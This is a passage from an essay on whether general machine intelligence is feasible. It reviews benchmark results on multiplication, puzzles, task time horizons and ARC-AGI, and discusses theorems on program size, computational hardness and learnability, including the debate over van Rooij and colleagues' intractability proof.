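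Commercial models have since become much better at multiplying longer numbers. Yuntian Deng said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled beyond nine digits. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2 percent of a set of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8 percent with maximal reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from more computation per answer.

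Results from 2026 vary with the test. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50 percent up to eight digits, and every model failed at fifteen. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 questions correctly. The hardest required multiplying two nine-digit numbers, which no model had managed in May 2025.

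| Digits in each number | Possible problems | One-digit products | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 810,000 | 9 | GPT-4 in 2023: 59% |
| 4 | 81 million | 16 | GPT-4 in 2023: about 4% |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | 25 | Specially trained GPT-2 in 2023: 96% |
| 9 | 810 quadrillion | 81 | Three models in June 2026: all correct |
| 15 | 8.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 225 | Every model in one 2026 study failed |

When the numbers being multiplied grow from four digits to nine, the number of possible problems rises ten-billion-fold, while the number of one-digit products needed to solve each one rises about fivefold. The models' progress is much easier to explain if difficulty depends on the number of one-digit products. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation and reports that accuracy depends strongly on the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. By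 that measure, 4,000 × 3,000 is far easier than 4,173 × 3,268, although both problems use four-digit numbers, because most of its steps are trivial.

### Four puzzles from Apple

In June 2025 a group at Apple applied the same idea to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.
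- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one another.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, a solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

They tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, while generating less text. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones both kinds' accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In Checker Jumping it began at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing at three pairs (11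 crossings).

The models also wrote longer chains of reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse the chains got shorter, even though the models had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. When the prompt included the solution method, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Their errors were also inconsistent. Claude sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

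Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may be running into fundamental barriers. They did not claim that a puzzle's difficulty for a model rises with the length of its solution. Claude was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, and they suspected that the web contains few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles.

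### A short program with a long output

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved with three instructions. To move n disks from the first peg to the third, move the n − 1 smaller disks to the second peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. The first and last instructions use the same method on a smaller stack. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

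| Disks | Possible arrangements | Moves in the shortest solution | Length of the program |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 243 | 31 | a few lines |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,023 | the same |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 32,767 | the same |

The program stays the same length as disks are added, and it never has to search, because the method fixes every move. But the list of moves grows exponentially, unlike the plans for toy blocks, which need at most two moves per block. At one move per second, a person would need about nine hours for 15 disks. Someone who fails to write out the whole list may not know the method, may make a mistake, or may stop before the end.

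### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that Apple's group had confused these possibilities. He credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later described the comment as a joke that had spread further than he expected, but some of its points were serious. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

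He also noticed that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three had no solution, yet the study had counted the models' answers to them as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that removed the impossible crossings and the towers of more than twelve disks. They pointed out that the collapse came well before either limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Lawsen had accepted that the collapse came early, and suggested that models misjudge how much they can write. That misjudgment could explain why a list of moves stops, but not why it contains an illegal move.

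Shojaee and colleagues also defended the ban on programs. They argued that code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so writing it shows little reasoning, and that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows that software can solve it. This is a fair reason to exclude tools from a test of unaided reasoning. It is less relevant to whether general machine intelligence is feasible, because a machine that writes a correct program and runs it has solved the puzzle at every size. A better test would use an unfamiliar puzzle for which the model has to invent the program.

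*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) partly supports both sides. The researchers let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, the models handled more than 100 pairs.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because with a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody leaves their partner. Moving a hundred pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they just alternate between those two moves. Three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings, but working out the order takes some thought. The number of people and the length of the solution are therefore both poor measures of how hard the puzzle is.

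### How mistakes accumulate

Long tasks are difficult even for a system that has a correct plan. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing n steps is p<sup>n</sup>, and half of all runs fail within ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Reliability per step | Steps until half of runs fail | Tallest tower solved at least half the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
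| 99% | about 69 | 6 disks |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 9 disks |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 12 disks |
| 99.999% | about 69,300 | 16 disks |

A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. A solver that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would complete 88 percent of its attempts with seven disks, 60 percent with nine, 13 percent with eleven and 2 percent with twelve. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right. This can't fully explain Apple's results, since a constant error rate would not make a model fail at an earlier move on a larger tower.

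Dziri and colleagues proved a more general version of the formula. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let c be the chance that a step starting from a wrong result leads back to a right one. As the number of steps grows, the probability of being right approaches a limit no higher than c/(c + ε). They assume that c is much smaller than ε, which makes this limit almost zero, because a model that makes a mistake in a multiplication will rarely reach the right number by luck.

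But a system that checks its work can recover on purpose. If ε is 1 percent and c is 9 percent, the limit is 90 percent, however long the task. So the proof shows that long tasks are hopeless for a system that rarely corrects its mistakes, and only experiments can show whether AI systems are like that.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word after another and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when small models were nearly perfect on a single step. Models made more mistakes when their context already contained their earlier mistakes, so errors were not independent. Larger models without a reasoning phase had the same weakness, but reasoning models largely avoided it. GPT-5 could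 carry out more than 1,000 steps in one answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

The table also shows that raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent, a small gain on a test of single steps, makes a task ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

A system can also become more reliable by repeating each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was several votes ahead. If a single answer is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million. The experiment shows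 that accumulating mistakes need not stop a long computation. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, so it doesn't show that a model can organise such a computation without help.

### Tasks measured in hours

Most work doesn't come in equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes. It gives the same tasks to AI systems, and calls the length at which a system succeeds half the time its 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours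 are unreliable with its present tasks.

In a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord showed that a simple model roughly fits METR's earlier data. In the model, a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, the half-life. A system with a 16-hour half-life would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The headline 50 percent figure therefore greatly overstates the length of task a system can handle when the work needs high reliability.

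Ord noted that people's success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, possibly because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also warned that the model might not hold for other sets of tasks. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of 59 minutes at its 50 percent success threshold and about 15 minutes at its 80 percent threshold, where the half-life model would have predicted 19 minutes.

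A system can have a long horizon within a narrow domain. METR's main tasks come mostly from software and related technical work. In July 2025 METR compared horizons across other fields, using existing benchmarks and rougher estimates of human time. The best systems had horizons of about an hour or more in several kinds of programming, mathematics and science questions, but only about two minutes when operating a computer through its screen. Horizons were growing in nearly every field, though Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly than the language models. Skill at long tasks was therefore spreading across domains, but very unevenly, and a system's horizon in software was a poor guide to its horizon elsewhere.

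### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed his ARC tests to prevent builders from preparing a system for each task. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a hidden rule is applied, such as filling in every enclosed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the designers keep some of the tasks secret.

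According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 percent until 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this was not strong evidence of intelligence, because a program can solve such tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. In most real situations, people have no ready-made list of operations and can't test a solution before acting on it. ARC Prize's figures give this objection some support, since o3 used about 172 times as much computation to score 87.5 percent as to score 75.7 percent. But ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per task, so high scores no longer require enormous computation.

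ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to combine. That year's competition limited computing resources, and the winner scored 24 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels add new rules. In a preview with six games, organisers ranked programs by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that exploited this ranking. Without prior training, it mapped the screens it had reached and systematically tried untested actions. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, more than the language models it was compared with. The limits allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, which was often enough for brute force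 to work in such small worlds.

The full test therefore divides the number of actions people take by the number the player takes, and squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets about 1 percent for that level, even if it wins. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised April) reports that people can solve every game, while the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The system could have won more than one level in 200, because very inefficient wins add little to the score.

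Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and sends the model's chosen action back to the game. The foundation uses the same harness for models from different companies, so 62.7 percent is the figure to compare with earlier scores.

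Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text and images available to it at each moment. The 37-point difference reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time. It suggests that many of Astra's losses on the standard harness came from poor access to what had happened earlier in a game, not from an inability to work out the rules. A score therefore measures a model and its surrounding software together. However, OpenAI's features are not written for one particular game, unlike the chess knowledge that Deep Blue's builders put in by hand.

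The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The games are still restricted domains, with few objects, fixed rules and a goal that a computer can check. But Astra's builders could not prepare it for each hidden game. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about six months is therefore better evidence of general learning ability than any single game could provide, although it does not measure how well that ability carries over to a hospital ward or a busy street.

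## What the theorems prove about feasibility, 1949 to 2026

These test results describe systems people have built. To conclude that general machine intelligence is infeasible, a critic has to rule out every possible system, including those nobody has thought of yet, and only a proof could do that. Several theorems look like candidates because each concerns a quantity that grows exponentially or very probably does.

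### Counting programs

The theorem closest to premise 3 of the argument from combinatorial growth concerns program length. Suppose k yes-or-no features describe each situation, and a program has to answer yes or no in every situation. There are 2<sup>k</sup> situations and 2<sup>2<sup>k</sup></sup> ways of assigning answers to them. Mathematicians call each assignment a function. Two features give four situations and 16 functions.

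There is one string with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits and eight with three, which makes 15 strings shorter than four bits. Each program computes at most one function, so programs shorter than four bits can compute at most 15 of the 16 functions. At least one function therefore needs a program of four bits or more, and four bits are enough to list its answers in all four situations.

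There are fewer than 2<sup>L</sup> strings shorter than L bits. Fewer than one function in a thousand can therefore have a program more than ten bits shorter than its full table of answers, so nearly every function has no program much shorter than its table.

Claude Shannon used this kind of reasoning in *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). He counted electrical circuits instead of programs and proved that nearly all functions of k inputs need roughly 2<sup>k</sup>/k switches or more.

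| Features | Full table of answers | Switches that nearly every function needs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 128 bytes | about 100 |
| 20 | 131 kilobytes | about 52,000 |
| 30 | 134 megabytes | about 36 million |
| 40 | 137 gigabytes | about 27 billion |
| 300 | 2.5 × 10<sup>89</sup> bytes | about 7 × 10<sup>87</sup> |

Even the worst version of the patient-rating example, with thirty features, needs only 134 megabytes, which fits on any phone. With 300 features, the table would need about 20 billion bits for every atom in the observable universe. Better programmers or new learning methods could not reduce this, because the theorem covers all programs, however people find them. Yet 300 bits is not much information, only about as much as a question of 38 typed characters contains.

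However, the theorem is about nearly all functions, and the functions people care about may be among the exceptions. For example, a program can check whether more than half of 300 features are present just by counting them. Shannon also showed that functions with certain kinds of structure need far fewer switches than the rest. The theorem by Redhardt, Akram and Schug is about another structured class, for which the number of neurons grows only linearly with the number of modules.

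The functions needed for general intelligence are probably structured too. If people's answers to short questions made up a typical function of 300 inputs, no brain could produce them, because a brain has at most about 10<sup>15</sup> connections between nerve cells, too few to compute such a function. So if a program can reproduce what a brain does, one of roughly a brain's size should be enough. That program could still be very long, and the counting argument doesn't show how to find it.

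### Tables and rules

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored conversations. Its builders write down every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would pass an hour's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

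Nobody could build this machine. If the judge can choose among a million sensible remarks at each turn, the machine needs about 10<sup>120</sup> stored replies for the twentieth turn alone. Block knew this, but he was arguing about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought the impossible size was important. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), he imagined someone who can't add but must sum twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book. A book that lists the answers would need about 10<sup>200</sup> entries. A few pages could instead explain how to add one column and carry to the next, and anyone who memorized those pages would have learned to add. This method takes about 200 small additions in all.

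Levesque was responding to John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Searle let the reader assume that the book could take any form. Levesque argued that a book small enough to exist can't be a list of answers, so it has to contain something like the method for producing them.

The critics use the size of the table to suggest that a program for a wide domain would be too long. But if a program of ordinary length handles a domain that large, its builders or its training must have found some structure in it. This inference is limited, because many programs are neither a complete table nor a correct method. For example, a program could add only the leading digits and the last column, which would give the first two digits of most sums and the last digit of every sum but get the middle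 wrong. GPT-3's multiplication worked on problems of familiar sizes but failed on larger ones, so a compact program may have found structure that covers little beyond the test.

### How long a general predictor has to be

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result about generality in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He considered predictors, programs that guess each bit of an endless sequence before reading it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

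For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never gets right. The program repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of its guess. It adds a few instructions to the predictor, so it is only slightly longer. No predictor can therefore learn all sequences, and one that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must be at least about n bits long.

The necessary length grows linearly with n. Legg also describes a predictor about n + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits long, apart from a constant, that learns all these sequences. Raising n from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly doubles the predictor's length, while the number of programs that might have generated the sequence rises by a factor of about 10<sup>301</sup>.

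Legg's predictor is fairly short, but running it would take far too long. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, and the number of programs grows exponentially with n, reaching about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> at n = 100. Legg's proof allows this because it sets no limit on time, memory or data. The builder would also have to supply the number of those programs that produce output forever. No general method can compute that number, so writing the predictor is, in general, impossible.

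Legg's kind of generality also goes far beyond anything people have. A good cipher can turn a short key into an endless stream of bits that nobody can predict without the key, and his predictor would have to learn every such stream. Less general predictors can be tiny and still learn some sequences much more complex than themselves. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition will eventually learn any repeating pattern, even if one repetition contains a billion random bits. The theorem supports Papert's view that a very capable system has to be big, but its growth rate gives no reason to call such a system infeasible.

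### Hard problems and toy blocks

Other theorems concern search time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, such as whether a delivery van can visit all its customers within 200 miles. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

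Finding some plan for rearranging toy blocks is easy, but Gupta and Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest one is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from what they called deadlocks. Suppose block A stands on B, block C stands on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Neither can move to its final place, because the other is in the way. One of them has to go on the table first, so the shortest plan takes three moves: A to the table, C onto B, and A onto D. In a large problem, many deadlocks can overlap, and setting one block aside may break several at once, which makes it hard to choose the fewest blocks to set aside. Gupta and Nau showed that without deadlocks, a simple method finds the shortest plan quickly.

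The results are worse for planners that have to work in any domain. Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) analysed a standard way of describing planning tasks, using yes-or-no facts, a goal, and actions that each have conditions and change some of the facts. Bylander proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such problems are at least as hard as anything in NP, and probably harder. Bylander had to restrict the actions severely to make the problem tractable.

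One reason is that plans can be very long. Thirty facts, each true or false, allow over a billion situations, and a goal may require passing through a large share of them, as the Tower of Hanoi does on a smaller scale. Another reason is that Bylander's planner has to accept any list of actions, however contrived. These theorems support the critics on one point, by showing that a planner's success with blocks is no evidence that the same method will be fast everywhere.

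### How far the replies go

NP-hardness concerns growth in the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how much work a particular problem takes. Even the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth can mislead at moderate sizes. At size 100, a method whose work grows as n<sup>10</sup> takes 10<sup>20</sup> steps, while one that grows as 1.1<sup>n</sup> takes about 14,000. The exponential method becomes slower only when n is nearly 700.

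The essayist Gwern Branwen collected the standard replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One is that typical instances may be much easier than the worst ones. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, and twenty cities already allow about 61 quadrillion routes, yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 locations. This reply works only if the instances that come up are easy, which is not guaranteed. Cryptographers look for problems whose typical instances are hard, and encryption works because they seem to have found some.

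Another reply is that people rarely need the best answer. According to Gwern, by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. When rearranging toy blocks, a planner can leave correctly placed blocks alone and move every other block to the table and then to its final place. This takes at most twice the minimum number of moves, because each misplaced block has to move at least once. But for some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, even a rough approximation is NP-hard. And an answer that is nearly right can be useless, as with a password or a mathematical proof.

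A builder can also divide a problem into parts. A hundred yes-or-no decisions allow about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, but if they form ten groups of ten and decisions in one group do not affect the others, a program has to examine only 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. If every group interacts with every other, the program may have to examine all 10<sup>30</sup>. Interactions can be easy to miss, as with the Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

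Finally, builders can change the problem. Gwern mentions warehouse owners who put white lines or barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are. This is sensible engineering, but anyone who offers it as an answer to the critics concedes a lot, because it makes the domain small again. McCarthy had made the same point about the automatic landing system and its guaranteed clear runway.

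The theorems also apply to people. A person stacking blocks doesn't find the shortest plan for a large pile, and nobody considers this a failure of general intelligence. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that limits of this kind plausibly apply to brains as much as to electronic computers, and that a machine would only need heuristics that are imperfect but better than ours. Chess and Go show this can happen. Both games are extremely hard in the theoretical sense when generalized to boards of any size, yet programs beat the best human players on the standard boards.

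The essay is partly a reply to the writer Ramez Naam, who uses the growth of difficulty to argue that rapid self-improvement would fizzle out. He argues that if the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design a successor only about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. But his example starts with an AI that people have already built, so it can't show that building one is infeasible.

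### A proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to extend results about hard problems to general intelligence. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

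They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she can use any method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program that fits in her available memory and behaves like a person in new situations slightly more often than chance. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time.

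If n bits describe a situation, doing "slightly" better than chance means having an advantage of at least 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d, once n is large. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, an advantage of one in a million would be enough.

The proof connects this task with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw as many examples as it wants, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. The solver knows that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and it has to find out which. Trying all the programs would take too long, since there are about 2<sup>k</sup> of them, and the labels may look random even if a short program produced them. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard.

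From there the argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, with each string as a situation and each label as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If one of the programs beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If none does, there is no such predictor.

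Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They also think the theorem rules out building a mind in parts. Even if engineers could model each capacity separately, combining the models would have to be intractable, because otherwise building the whole mind would be tractable.

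Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake at the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, where nothing guarantees that it will work. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for both sources of data, which makes the switch easy to miss.

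Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so it would equally show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

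The error is to assume that one case must be as hard as the worst case in its class. Guerzhoy compares it with a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The problem becomes easy if every condition in the formula mentions at most two variables, so a proof that a particular formula is hard has to draw on that formula's properties. In the same way, a proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn needs some mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

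The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every source of examples, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known results of this kind. People have the same limitation, since nobody learns to read well-encrypted messages by looking at many of them.

A defender of the theorem might answer that human behaviour is complicated enough to contain the hard cases. A person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, so examples of human behaviour include encryption. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the person's written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the data omit the steps and the secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result, so the machine's failure would not make it less human-like. He doesn't claim to rule out every repair of this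 kind, but a successful one would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters. It would also have to deal with methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human data, as those of image-recognition networks suit photographs.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that present systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, and they apply their argument to individual capacities such as language. Writing is a human behaviour that language models predict. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 under the corrected scaling law means that it gives the token a person actually wrote a geometric mean probability of about 14 percent. A random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01 percent of the time. For written text, this contradicts the claim that present systems fail the standard, although success at one size can't refute a theorem about growth.

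Van Rooij and Guest still maintain, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that making AI systems that approximate human cognition is intractable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they rely on, such as intractability or unlearnability, and uses the 2024 proof to show how precise definitions can expose a flaw. This paper may not be an independent assessment, because the University of Toronto, where Guerzhoy works, hosts it.

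Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, but it refutes only the proof of infeasibility. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown general machine intelligence to be inevitable, and he does not estimate how much data or computation it would take.

### Human brains as an example

People often answer claims of impossibility by pointing out that human beings exist. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and has general intelligence, so any argument implying that no physical system of reasonable size and speed could have it must contain a mistake. This refutes the inference that nothing could cope with the world because it allows too many combinations.

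Applying the example to computers also requires assuming that a computer can do what a brain does. Van Rooij and colleagues grant this assumption and still reach their conclusion, because their theorem is about finding the program. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Engineers may still be unable to find a working design with the resources they have, even though brains show that at least one exists.

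Evolution found one, which gives some idea of how much computation the search might take. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its first thirty years or so. She put the total for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history at about 10<sup>41</sup>. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, close to the smaller figure, and did not produce general intelligence. But evolution supplied the structure that an infant's brain starts with, so an engineer who also has to find that structure may need more. The larger figure is 10<sup>17</sup> times the smaller one, and we can't tell from the existence of brains how much computation between the two an engineer would need.

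Even the larger figure isn't a firm upper limit. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. If evolving intelligence takes extraordinary luck, a single rerun of evolution would probably fail to produce it. They also considered octopuses and crows, which evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors. These cases make it less likely that the earlier stages required extraordinary luck, but no other species has independently reached human-level intelligence.

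There are also reasons to expect that finding a general design will take much less search. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so most of its search had little to do with intelligence, and it could not plan ahead. Engineers can choose their goal, copy useful parts from one design to another, and train networks on what people have already written. They also don't have to search blindly when they can test one part of a design at a time, as in the patient-rating example when each feature acts separately. The amount of search needed depends on how often partial success points toward further success. No theorem in this section settles that, and the records of learned systems are better evidence.

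In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the assumption that computers can do what brains do, on grounds other than combinatorial growth. They argue that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They claim that nobody can ever construct such a model for a complex system like the brain, and they compare the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. By their argument, engineers could not build a machine that matches even a crow. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown at most that existing mathematical methods are inadequate, not that no other methods could work. He also doubts that a machine needs exact predictions, since people act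 without them. A driverless car, for example, has to be about as safe as a human driver, which does not require a mathematical proof that it will never crash. A machine might also do what a mind does without copying how a brain does it, much as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Landgrebe and Smith say that they consider and reject such alternatives elsewhere in the book, but their conclusion requires showing that no alternative could work, which is much harder than showing that the brain is difficult to model.
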